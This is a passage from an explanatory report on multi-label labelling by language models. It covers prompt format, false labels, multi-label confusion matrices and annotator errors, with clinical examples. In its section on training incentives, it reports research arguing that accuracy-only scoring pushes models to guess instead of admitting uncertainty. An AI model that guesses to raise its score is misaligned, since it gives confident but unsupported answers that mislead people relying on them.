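The order of the parts within an answer can greatly change the number of labels a model assigns. *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding* (Choo and Hong, 2026) used 1,441 comments that users in South Korean hospitals had sent about a clinical decision support program. Two models sorted each comment into one of seven domains, such as technology or organisation, and could add a second domain.

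In the standard format, the model named the main domain and then either a second one or "NONE". In the alternative, it first listed every relevant domain and then chose the main one from its list. Choo and Hong also tried extra instructions, such as a reminder that words like "because" often connect two domains. The share of comments that received only one domain was:

| Prompt | Magistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
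|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Standard format with the most effective instructions | 78.0% | 22.6% |
| List first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| List first with extra instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Choo and Hong suggest that "NONE" is an easy default once the model has chosen a main domain. If the list comes first, the model has to determine how many domains apply before it can rank them.

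They did not score whether the added domains were correct, but they had people annotate 150 of the comments. The annotators found a single domain in 16.7% to 41.3% of them. If those 150 are typical, the standard format made Magistral miss a second domain in more than half of all comments, and listing first made Qwen3 add an unsupported one to at least a sixth. One comment consisted only of "XAI", short for explainable AI, and still received a second domain. Magistral's 19.1% falls within the human range, so it gave a second domain about as often as people did, but it could still have chosen the wrong domains or the wrong comments.

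There is some reason to suspect that it did. With the same extra instructions, switching to listing first raised the number of comments with a second domain from about 290 to about 1,170. Organisation accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase, rising from about 90 comments to about 760. Organisational problems may be that common, or Magistral may have added the domain just to fill a second entry.

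The prompt for listing first also told the models to include any domain with a relevance as low as 2 out of 10, and the extra instructions said that assigning only one domain should be rare. Some of the added labels probably came from these instructions rather than from the order. A clinical team that uses this format could leave out the threshold, but it could not assume it would get the same figures.

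Worked examples are another way to get more labels. When Choo and Hong gave Magistral examples, it used a second domain more often, but it also copied the examples' content, which fits Ma and colleagues' results. The share of technology comments that it filed under interface and features ranged from 28.1% to 52.9%, depending on the set of examples.

### What happens without a list

Letting a model list labels freely creates a different problem, because it can name the same thing in many ways. In *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026), three small models labelled 13,210 reports of software problems without a list of labels to choose from. Each model produced between 5,925 and 8,020 different labels, and about six in ten of those appeared on only one report. Some were synonyms, such as "ui" and "user interface". A hospital database could similarly end up with separate entries for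 "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". Someone has to decide which names match before counting errors, and every mistake in that matching will be counted as an unsupported label, an omission or both.

Gemma gave an average of 2.7 labels per report, Qwen 3.0 and Llama 4.9. The software's developers had given about two per report in a later batch. Much of the difference between the models and the developers may reflect how sparing the developers were.

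Johnston and colleagues found evidence of this when the models had to choose from the developers' own lists. In one case, a developer had given a request to run Docker tests in parallel only the label "task". The models called it an enhancement related to containers, which is accurate and more informative but counted as two false positives. For 24 of the 67 reports the lead author reviewed, at least one model set-up gave more technically detailed labels than the developers had.

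### Every absent label is a chance to be wrong

Even a model that rarely errs on any one label will add labels regularly if the list is long. Suppose a list has 30 labels, a note supports three of them, and the model correctly rejects each of the other 27 with a probability of 97%. For $A$ absent labels and a specificity of $s$, the expected number of false labels per note is

$$A(1-s) = 27 \times 0.03 = 0.81$$

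If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label in the note is

$$1 - s^A = 1 - 0.97^{27} \approx 0.56$$

If a model is right about 97% of absent labels and each note has 27 of them, it will add an average of 0.81 false labels per note, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, more than half of the notes will contain at least one false label. Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing note can mislead a model about several related conditions at once. Depending on the clustering, the share of notes with a false label could range from 3%, if each affected note received all 27, to 81%, if no note received more than one.

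The model over-predicts when it adds more false labels than it misses supported ones. With three supported labels per note and a recall of $r$, it misses $3(1-r)$ per note on average. When recall exceeds 73%, this is fewer than the 0.81 false labels it would add. At 90% recall, it would give 2.7 correct labels and 0.81 false ones per note, for a precision of 77% and a predicted-to-true ratio of 1.17.

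The same arithmetic applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' study of 29 conditions, where the average note had about 25 absent conditions. GPT-4 wrongly reported roughly 2% of those, or about one false label for every two notes. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly reported about 6%, or 1.4 per note.

A shorter list should therefore help, and Johnston and colleagues' results fit that prediction. They first gave the models all of a software project's labels except those about a report's status. The median project had 124 labels in total. They then gave the models only the labels that people had attached to the six or seven most similar earlier reports, usually about a dozen at most. Developers gave 2.05 labels per report.

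| Model | Labels per report, full list | Labels per report, short list | Precision, full list | Precision, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.60 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.40 | 1.91 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.84 | 1.86 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Precision and recall rose for all three models. The short lists removed absent labels, but they also carried information about which labels people had chosen for similar reports, which would help even if length made no difference. Johnston and colleagues did not try equally short lists that mixed the correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, which would separate the two effects.

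The arithmetic also assumes that specificity stays the same as the list grows. That is reasonable for separate yes/no questions, since each question contains only one label. With a closed list, a model may compare the labels with each other or overlook some of them, so its specificity could rise or fall.

### When typical patients override the text

Models have learned a lot about which conditions occur together, and they may report what is likely for a similar patient even if the note does not say so. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), for example, three models answered 2,000 simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. They answered each question twice, once from the report alone and once with details such as the patient's age, sex, race and insurance.

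One question was where the patient's "4th rib fx" (fracture) was, how big it was and what it looked like. The report's conclusion was that nothing relevant had changed since the previous image. Given only the report, Grok 4 answered that the report did not mention or confirm a fracture of that rib. Given the patient's details as well, it treated the fracture as real, described the usual recovery "especially at age 87" and added that Medicare should cover follow-up visits. Shin and colleagues conclude that the patient's age and history outweighed the text.

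The question in this case presupposed a fracture. Shin and colleagues had filled in their questions with terms from the reports, so this report probably mentioned a fracture somewhere, perhaps as the reason for the scan. If so, Grok may have treated a suspected or earlier fracture as a current finding. Its task was also to answer a patient's question rather than to assign labels. However, a labelling system does something similar when it prompts a model with "Does this patient have a rib fracture?" and supplies the patient's age along with the report.

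The overall results are less striking than the case. In 317 of 6,000 pairs of answers, the answer was accurate without the patient's details but inaccurate or incomplete with them. Of these, 94 (1.6% of all pairs) involved a hallucination. But the share of accurate answers fell by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so about 270 answers must have improved. None of the three declines was statistically significant on its own, although the odds of failure were slightly higher in the pooled analysis (odds ratio 1.11). Some answers probably changed only because the prompt was slightly different.

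Results from actual labelling give this explanation more support. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, most of the diagnoses that a model wrongly reported were based on symptoms alone. A symptom can make a diagnosis likely without establishing it, and the model seems to have reported likely diagnoses as if the text had stated them. This tendency would be hard to train away entirely, because the same knowledge lets a model recognise diabetes from a list of drugs when the labelling rules allow that inference.

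### Training that rewards an answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the way developers train and test models, and divides the problem into two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every document is correct. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, with equal numbers of each, according to how probable it finds them. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share that it sorts wrongly (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

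$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. A model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore generate many false ones. The paper's main example is birthdays, because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

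Like a person's birthday, the exact code for a rare disease is hard to predict from the name, so a model that writes codes from memory should often get rare ones wrong. This fits the results of Yock and colleagues, whose models over-predicted rare codes most when they worked from memory. The argument is less relevant to a model given the note and a short list of labels, since it does not have to recall an arbitrary fact.

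The second stage is the later training that turns the raw model into a useful assistant. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from an admission of ignorance. With a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, a guess pays only if its probability of being right, $p$, satisfies

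$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% confident, and a penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by their test scores, so Kalai and colleagues expect models to keep guessing.

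*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) reports an experiment in which four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer twice and replaced the answer with an abstention if the two disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

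Kalai and colleagues did not study labelling, so applying their argument to unsupported labels is an inference. The argument fits best when the model must choose between "yes", "no" and "not stated", and the score gives no credit for "not stated". It does not apply directly to the usual yes/no format, where "no" also covers notes that do not mention the condition. In that format, "no" earns full credit when the label is absent, so plain accuracy favours "yes" only when the label is more likely present than absent.

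F1 rewards guessing somewhat more. Suppose a system has given $G$ labels, $TP$ of them correct, and the reference standard has $R$. It now adds one more label, which has a probability $p$ of being correct. Its expected F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(TP+p)}{G+R+1} > \frac{2TP}{G+R}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If a system has an F1 of 0.70, adding any label with more than a 35% chance of being right will thus tend to raise its F1, even though most labels near that threshold will be wrong. A team that tunes its system for F1 will accept such labels, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

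There is also evidence against training incentives as a general explanation. All four commercial models in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues gave too few labels, although their developers had trained them extensively to be useful assistants. The instructions in the prompt may matter more. Hassan and colleagues' models over-predicted when instructed to choose the most probable label in unclear cases, whereas the models that labelled Bengali comments found too few hateful ones when instructed to answer "No" if unsure. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the instructions. A direct test of training incentives would train the same model with and without credit for answering "not stated", then count the unsupported labels each version gives on the same notes.

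## Counting errors with confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of true and predicted labels. In multi-label classification, the simplest version is a two-by-two table for each label. These tables are enough to calculate precision, recall and the other standard scores, but they don't show which labels a model mixes up. Several researchers have designed larger matrices to show this, and the same errors can look quite different depending on which matrix is used.

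### One small table per label

Suppose a model labels 100 invented psychiatric notes for suicidal ideation, suicide attempt, exposure to suicide and self-injury without suicidal intent. Assume for now that the reference standard is right, so that every false positive is an unsupported label and every false negative is an omission. The four two-by-two tables, stacked, are:

| Label | Reference standard | Model gave it | Model did not |
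|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | present (40) | 38 | 2 |
| | absent (60) | 12 | 48 |
| Attempt | present (30) | 27 | 3 |
| | absent (70) | 18 | 52 |
| Exposure | present (5) | 3 | 2 |
| | absent (95) | 2 | 93 |
| Self-injury | present (15) | 12 | 3 |
| | absent (85) | 3 | 82 |

Added up, they contain 80 true positives, 35 false positives, 10 false negatives and 275 true negatives. The micro-averaged scores follow directly:

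$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{80+35} = 0.70 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{80+10} = 0.89$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80+35+10} = 0.78 \qquad \text{predicted-to-true ratio} = \frac{115}{90} = 1.28$$

So the model finds most of the labels and gives 28% more than the reference standard contains. The scores for each label are less uniform:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Predicted-to-true ratio |
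|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Attempt | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Exposure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Self-injury | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Attempt makes up a third of the true labels but just over half of the false ones. Two in five of the patients this model labels as having attempted suicide have no attempt in their notes. The pooled precision of 0.70 is higher than the precision for attempt mainly because ideation, the most common label, has a precision of 0.76.

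The model found three of the five exposure cases, but five cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from 15% to 95%, while the interval for ideation (38 out of 40) runs from 83% to 99%. Exposure is so rare that missing all five cases would only have lowered pooled recall from 0.89 to 0.86. Narrowing the interval for exposure to about ten points either side would take around 100 cases, which at this frequency means labelling 2,000 randomly chosen notes. Searching the records for notes likely to mention another person's suicide, and measuring recall on those, would require less labelling, although the search might over-represent cases that are easy to find.

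### Which labels does the model confuse?

The table for attempt contains 18 false positives, but nothing about the notes they came from. To find out, split the 70 notes without an attempt according to whether they contain ideation:

| Reference standard | Notes | Model added attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation but no attempt | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Neither | 52 | 6 | 12% |

The model wrongly adds a suicide attempt label to two thirds of the notes that contain only ideation, nearly six times the rate for notes with neither. If the 18 errors were distributed at random among the 70 notes, we would expect four or five in notes with ideation, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000. This pattern indicates conflation, with the model often treating thoughts of suicide as an attempt.

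Now imagine a second model that puts five of its 18 false attempts in notes with ideation and 13 in notes with neither. It wrongly adds an attempt to 28% of the first group and 25% of the second. The two models can have identical two-by-two tables, and therefore identical precision, recall and F1, but they need different repairs. A sharper definition of "attempt" might help the first model, while the second seems to add attempts almost regardless of ideation.

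The split also helps predict how a model will perform elsewhere. Suppose a crisis service has 100 notes, of which 20 contain an attempt, 60 contain ideation alone and 20 contain neither. If the first model's error rates stay the same, it will find 18 of the attempts and wrongly label about 42 other notes as attempts, for a precision of 30%, half its precision in the test. On a general medical ward, the 12% error rate on notes with neither would matter more, because nearly all notes are of that kind. With 10 attempts, 20 notes with ideation alone and 970 with neither, the model would find nine attempts and wrongly label about 125 other notes as attempts, 112 of them notes with neither.

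A high share in one row suggests that the model confuses two concepts, but doesn't prove it. Notes about suicidal thoughts are also more likely to contain the word "attempt", as in "denies previous attempts", so the model may be overlooking negations instead. Someone has to read the 12 notes to find out.

Anyone can run the same comparison for other pairs of labels. For a false label $j$ and another label $k$, it is

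$$\frac{\text{share of notes given } j \text{, among those with } k \text{ but not } j}{\text{share of notes given } j \text{, among those with neither}}$$

which is 5.8 for attempt and ideation. With four labels there are 12 such comparisons, since the order matters. With the 29 conditions in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues there would be 812, and some would look alarming by chance. It makes sense to write down the suspected pairs first and treat any others as something to test on new notes.

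### Tables of whole label sets

Treating each combination of labels as a separate category shows the errors more fully. Ideation and attempt have four possible combinations. The following table uses the same 100 notes and ignores the other two labels. The counts above do not determine every cell, so the table includes some additional invented numbers.

| Reference standard | Model: neither | Model: ideation only | Model: attempt only | Model: both | Total |
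|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 52 |
| Ideation only | 0 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 18 |
| Attempt only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 22 |

Each note appears once, and the correct ones are on the diagonal. In the second row, the model added attempt to ideation in 11 notes and replaced ideation with attempt in only one. So when it wrongly assigns attempt to these notes, it usually assigns ideation as well.

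In the third row, five of the eight notes with an attempt alone also received the ideation label, a similar error in the other direction. No labelling rule would count ideation as an attempt, but this error may be more forgivable. A person who attempted suicide presumably thought about it first, and whether an old attempt counts as ideation depends on the labelling rules.

The trouble starts when the table has to cover every label. Four labels have 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, so the complete matrix is 16 by 16 and has 256 cells. With 100 notes, at least 156 cells must be empty. Exposure belongs to eight of the 16 combinations but occurs in only five notes, so at least three of those eight rows contain no notes at all. For $n$ labels, the number of cells is

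$$2^n \times 2^n = 2^{2n}$$

A confusion matrix with a row and a column for every combination of labels would have about 290 quadrillion cells for 29 conditions. *Open Evaluation Tool for Layout Analysis of Document Images* (2017), which deals with historical manuscripts where one pixel can be both text and decoration, calls this kind of matrix impractical and "arguably impossible" for a person to interpret efficiently.

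Classifiers trained on label combinations face the same sparsity. In *Random k-Labelsets for Multi-Label Classification*, Tsoumakas, Katakis and Vlahavas note that when there are many labels, the number of combinations can become very large, and many combinations have very few examples. They split the labels into small random subsets and train a classifier on the combinations within each. For error analysis, it is better to choose the subsets deliberately, as with ideation and attempt here.

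*Neo* (2021), a system for displaying confusion matrices, offers several ways to reduce a large matrix to a readable size. An analyst can fix the value of one label and look at the errors in another, as in the split of the false attempts. The analyst can also leave labels out, as the four-by-four table does with exposure and self-injury, or nest one label's categories inside another's. Each view depends on the analyst knowing what to look for.

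A stricter score for label sets is exact match, the share of notes for which the model gave every correct label and no others. In the example, the model was right about both ideation and attempt in 68 of the 100 notes. Its ten errors on exposure and self-injury could fall in up to ten of those 68 notes, so exact match on all four labels is between 58% and 68%. The share of separate decisions it got right is much higher, at 355 of 400, or 89%, but a program that never gave any label would score 78% on this measure.

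### One matrix with an extra row and column

When each text has exactly one label, a confusion matrix with one row and one column per label is enough to count the errors. Every text belongs in one cell, and the cells off the diagonal show which labels the model confuses. A note with two true labels and three predicted ones doesn't fit in one cell, because there are six possible pairs of a true label and a predicted label.

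Heydarian, Doyle and Samavi (2022), in *MLCM*, proposed a confusion matrix for multi-label problems. They argue that averages such as precision and recall don't show clearly where false positives and false negatives come from. Their method sorts multi-label problems into three categories, and they demonstrated it on heart recordings with nine classes and film posters with 18. *Deep learning enhanced mixed integer optimization* (2024), which uses the matrix for a different kind of problem, describes its extra column, which counts true labels that the classifier failed to predict, and its extra row, which is for cases with no true label.

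Some cases are then easy to place in the matrix. A correct label goes on the diagonal. If the model misses attempt and adds no unsupported label, the error goes in the attempt row under "no predicted label". If it predicts attempt for a note that supports no label, the error goes in the "no true label" row under attempt. If it misses ideation and wrongly predicts attempt, the two errors pair naturally in the ideation row and the attempt column.

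The difficult case is a note where the model finds ideation correctly and adds attempt. No true label is left over to pair with the false one. One rule is to charge the false attempt to ideation anyway, since ideation is the true label in the note. Applied to the four-by-four table above, this gives:

| Reference standard | Ideation | Attempt | No predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 38 | 12 | 1 |
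| Attempt | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| No true label | 7 | 6 | 41 |

The matrix now shows the 12 false attempt labels in notes with ideation. But the ideation row adds up to 51, even though only 40 notes have ideation. The other 11 entries are there because 11 notes appear twice, once for the correct label and once for the added one. Dividing 38 by 51 gives 75%, which someone could easily mistake for the model's recall, but the actual recall is 38 out of 40, or 95%.

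A second rule is to pair a false label only with a missed one, and to put every other false label in the bottom row:

| Reference standard | Ideation | Attempt | No predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempt | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| No true label for the error | 12 | 17 | 41 |

The first two rows now add up to 40 and 30, so recall is easy to calculate. However, the matrix now shows almost none of the conflation between ideation and attempts. Eleven of the 17 false attempt labels in the bottom row come from notes with ideation, and the matrix doesn't separate them from the other six.

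Both matrices describe the same 100 notes and the same errors, so the choice of rule is a convention that depends on whether the user cares more about confusion between labels or correct row totals. The name of Heydarian and colleagues' extra row, for cases with no true label, fits the first rule better because a note with ideation has a true label. *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) is closer to the second rule. It pairs predictions with true classes in a label hierarchy, then counts surplus predictions as false positives and surplus true classes as false negatives.

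With more than two labels, the first rule requires another decision. If a note supports ideation and exposure, and the model assigns both but adds self-injury, the false label could go in the ideation row, the exposure row or both. Putting it in one row implies that the model confused that label with self-injury, for which there is no evidence. Putting it in both rows counts one error twice.

There is no settled standard for multi-label confusion matrices. Krstinić, Braović and colleagues (2020) took up the problem in *Multi-label Classifier Performance Evaluation with Confusion Matrix*, two years before Heydarian and colleagues. Two members of the earlier group and a third researcher later disputed Heydarian and colleagues' statement that no similar work existed, in *Comments on “MLCM”* (Krstinic, Seric and Slapnicar, 2023). Erbani, Portier and colleagues (2024) note in *Confusion Matrices*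 that researchers have proposed various matrices for different kinds of classification problem.

The term "multi-label confusion matrix" can refer to different things. The function `sklearn.metrics.multilabel_confusion_matrix` in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, produces a separate two-by-two table for each label, so it doesn't show which labels the model confuses with each other. Heydarian and colleagues' software, listed on PyPI as *MLCM creates a 2D Multi-Label Confusion Matrix*, builds a single table. Before relying on any such program, users should test it on a made-up note for which ideation is correctly found and attempt is wrongly added, to see where the program counts the false label. A published matrix should come with its allocation rule, because readers may otherwise mistake an effect of the rule for a tendency of the model.

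### Ideation and attempt in real psychiatric notes

Huang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, on psychiatric records with the same four labels as in the example. The models generated all the labels for each note, and the researchers evaluated the results with scores for whole label sets and a multi-label confusion matrix. GPT-3.5 did best overall after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), with a partial match accuracy of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4.5 with guided prompts did better across the different label sets, including rare ones.

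Both results can hold because overall scores depend mostly on common labels and combinations. A model can do well on ideation and attempt and still fail on notes that combine exposure with self-injury. The fine-tuned model might be the better choice for a hospital that mainly needs to count patients with suicidal thoughts, while a hospital looking for bereaved patients would have more reason to try GPT-4.5. Scores for rare label sets are also the least certain, for the same reason that recall for exposure was so uncertain in the invented test.

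Huang and colleagues found that the models systematically confused ideation with attempt and tended toward "cautious over labeling". The reported F1 of 0.91 could not have shown either pattern, because F1 does not distinguish added labels from missed ones.

"Cautious" presumably means that the models gave a label in doubtful cases to avoid missing a patient at risk. Together, the two findings suggest, but do not prove, that the models often added attempt to ideation, or ideation to attempt, and less often swapped one for the other. It matters a good deal which label they added more often, because later clinicians may treat a false record of a suicide attempt as part of the patient's history.

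The evidence for some label sets can be thin. In a related experiment, Li, one of Huang's co-authors, compared fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, on 500 initial psychiatric evaluation notes. Ideation was present in 294 notes, attempt in 265, self-injury in 94 and exposure in only 22. The first two counts add up to 559, so at least 59 notes contain both ideation and attempt. A model that learned to give these two labels together would therefore often be right.

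The four models had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.79 when a note's labels had to match exactly, and between 0.88 and 0.90 under a more relaxed rule. The scoring rule therefore affected the results more than the choice of model did. Before comparing Huang and colleagues' partial match score of 0.94 with another system's score, a hospital would have to check that both scores were calculated with the same credit for a partly correct set of labels.

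Li's examples also show why these labels are hard to keep apart. A patient who tried to slit his throat a year ago is labeled as having made an attempt, while one who cut his forearm several times with a razor is labeled with self-injury. The actions are similar, and the label depends on whether the patient meant to die, which a note may not mention. In another case, a patient had told staff that the next time someone saw him would be at his funeral, but later denied suicidal thoughts. o3-mini assigned the ideation label, reasoning that the clinicians' observations took precedence over the denial. If the annotator had given the denial more weight, the model's label would have looked like a false positive.

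OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The labels are still as similar to each other, though, and testing for conflation requires only the labels from the two sources and a spreadsheet.

### Plotting predicted against true rates

With dozens of labels, even two-by-two tables become tedious to read. It is quicker to plot each label as a point, with the share of texts the model gave it to on the vertical axis and the share that have it in the reference standard on the horizontal axis. The model over-predicts labels above the diagonal and under-predicts those below it. In the invented test, ideation and attempt are both above the diagonal, because the model gave ideation to 50% of texts when 40% have it, and attempt to 45% when 30% have it.

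*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* makes this comparison for 20 topics in 1,000 Reuters news articles. It tests two versions of the eight-billion-parameter model LLaDA, asking about each topic separately. The base version assigned some topics, such as company earnings, too often and most rare topics too seldom. With the version trained further to follow instructions, the average gap between predicted and true rates fell from 10.45% to 5.54%, and macro-averaged F1 rose from 38.2% to 67.2%. The two versions differ only in that further training, but its public documentation is not detailed enough to tell which part of it caused the change.

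The articles have an average of 1.2 topics out of 20, so the average true rate is about 6%. If the gaps between predicted and true rates are in percentage points, a program that never assigned any topic would have an average gap of about 6 points, much smaller than the base version's and barely larger than the improved version's, even though its recall would be zero. When most labels are rare, a small average gap is weak evidence of accuracy, and it is better to look at each label's predicted rate relative to its true rate.

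The plot is most useful for catching gross failures, such as a label that every text receives. When the base version of LLaDA had to fill in answers for the whole list at once, it gave the first topic, company earnings, to every news article, although the true share was about 40%. On a set of Reddit comments with emotions as labels, it gave the first one, admiration, to 99.4% of comments, against a true rate of about 5%. When the labels were reordered, the problem moved to whichever came first. Micro-averaged F1 on the news articles barely differed between the faulty format (41.6%) and separate questions (40.6%), because earnings is such a common topic. Macro-averaged F1 was 10.9% with the faulty format and 38.2% with separate questions.

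Matching rates, like a predicted-to-true ratio of 1, do not show that the model labelled the right texts. In the invented test, exposure is exactly on the line, although the model wrongly applied the label to two of the five notes it gave it to and missed two others. A developer can also make the rates match on purpose. One method tried in the LLaDA study sets the threshold for "yes" so that the average number of labels per text matches the reference standard. This brings the overall predicted-to-true ratio close to 1 on the texts used for tuning, even if the model can barely tell which texts should have the labels.

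*MLMC* (2025), a tool for comparing multi-label classifiers, instead plots each label's precision against its recall. A small user study compared it with a confusion-matrix approach. On such a plot, exposure would be at 0.60 on both axes, far from the corner for a perfect label. The plot still shows the direction of error, because over-predicted labels have higher recall than precision and so fall on one side of the diagonal. Attempt, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60, would be clearly on that side. Neither plot would show that most of the false positives for attempt come from patients who had only thought about suicide.

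## Checking each error against the text

A confusion matrix counts disagreements between a model and the people who labelled the notes, so if the model assigns a correct label that the people missed, it counts as the model's error. Finding out who was right requires rereading the note. Several research teams have done this, and in two of their studies, most of the errors counted against the model were mistakes by the people who labelled the notes.

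### Whose error was it?

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* covers 100 neurology notes from one Chicago hospital and 17 categories of symptoms and signs, such as weakness, pain and falls. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each labelled every note. They agreed on 90.3% of the 1,700 note-category pairs. The neurologist alone settled the other 165, and in 72 of them chose the student's label over their own original one.

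Against this reference standard, GPT-5.2 had a macro-averaged precision of 0.734 and recall of 0.921, with 83 apparent false positives and 22 omissions. The researchers then reviewed the 83, using the passage that the model had quoted in support of each label:

| Finding | Labels | Text and label in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Probably valid | 45 | "Spastic paraparesis": weakness, spasticity |
| Ignored negation | 16 | "No ataxia": ataxia |
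| Weak inference | 12 | "On waiting list for therapist": psychiatric symptoms |
| Past condition taken as current | 6 | "Depression in past": psychiatric symptoms |
| Inferred from a drug | 4 | "Baclofen prescribed": spasticity |

Paraparesis is partial weakness of both legs, so the first phrase does support both labels. The two annotators also hardly agreed on spasticity. The student found it in 14 notes and the neurologist in six, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.13.

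Accepting the 45 labels would raise the model's pooled precision from 0.76 (262 of its 345 labels matched the reference standard) to 0.89 (307 of 345). The reference standard would also grow by 45 labels, which would lower the predicted-to-true ratio from 1.21 to 1.05 and remove most of the apparent over-prediction.

The researchers sensibly left their published scores unchanged. They did the review themselves while looking at the model's quotations, and they do not report any blinding. They did not review the 22 omissions, because a model provides no quotation for a label it leaves out. A review limited to apparent false positives can raise the model's precision but cannot lower it.

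Human labelling errors had an even larger effect in a study with a single yes/no question. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether patients had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the year before admission. The model had 41 apparent false positives and three apparent omissions on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital, each labelled by one research assistant. The researchers reread those 44 notes and found that the model had been right in 35 of the 41 apparent false positives and two of the three apparent omissions.

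The model's measured precision was 52% (45 of its 86 positive answers). Counting the 35 as correct raises precision to 93%. If the model and the assistants were right wherever they agreed, 81 patients had lived in such a facility, and the assistants had found only 46 of them. Goodman and colleagues had reread only the disagreements, so they did not adjust their scores.

This shows that a few oversights can greatly reduce measured precision when a label is rare. The assistants missed the label in about 3% of the notes, which cut the measured precision almost in half because only about 5% of the notes had the label.

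Other reviews found a smaller share of human errors. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model's findings with cancer registries. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) covers patients' social circumstances. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* covers text messages from people trying to quit smoking. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) labels biological processes in passages from research articles.

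| Texts | Disagreements reviewed | Share in which the reference standard was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admission notes, long-term care | 41 apparent false positives | 85% |
| Multiple-sclerosis notes | 83 apparent false positives | 54% |
| Lung cancer records | 134 apparent false positives | 48% |
| Messages about quitting smoking | All in the reduced test set | 45%, including 6% where both were wrong |
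| Notes on social circumstances | 78 errors of any kind | 29% |
| Research articles | 104 apparent false positives | 17% |

These percentages cover only the disagreements, and the reference standards as a whole are much more accurate. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports a check of 200 randomly chosen Japanese cases, of which eight (4%) had at least one reference label that needed correcting. The multiple-sclerosis review questioned only 45 of 1,700 reference labels (2.6%). Errors in a reference standard that is about 97% right can therefore still cause most of its disagreements with a good model. That share should rise as models improve, because the models will make fewer errors while the human errors stay in the data.

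### Types of unsupported label

After setting aside the valid labels, reviewers can sort the rest by cause. Different causes need different fixes, and some errors do more harm than others. The types below cover most of the errors the reviews found. All the example sentences are invented.

| Type | Sentence in the note | Unsupported label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored negation | Denies chest pain. | Chest pain |
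| Past taken as current | Treated for depression in 2011, well since. | Current depression |
| Family member or plan taken as a fact about the patient | Sister has asthma; will test patient next month. | Asthma |
| Condition inferred from a drug | Continues metformin. | Diabetes |
| Word match | Given the ward's standard leaflet on falls. | Falls |
| Wrong level of detail | Chest X-ray shows pneumonia. | Bacterial pneumonia |
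| Inference beyond the evidence | Has lost 6 kg and sleeps badly. | Depression |
| Value filled in where none was recorded | Seen at 14:00 with abdominal pain. | Sudden onset |

Ignored negation accounted for 16 of the 38 real errors in the multiple-sclerosis notes, the largest group. Processing steps that run after the language model can also lose a negation. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that converts findings into terms from a standard vocabulary. In 26 cases, this conversion turned an explicitly denied symptom into a positive term. It even converted "No remarkable family history" into hereditary fructose intolerance, an inherited metabolic disease. A reviewer who sees only the note and the final label would probably blame the language model, so it helps to save the output of every step.

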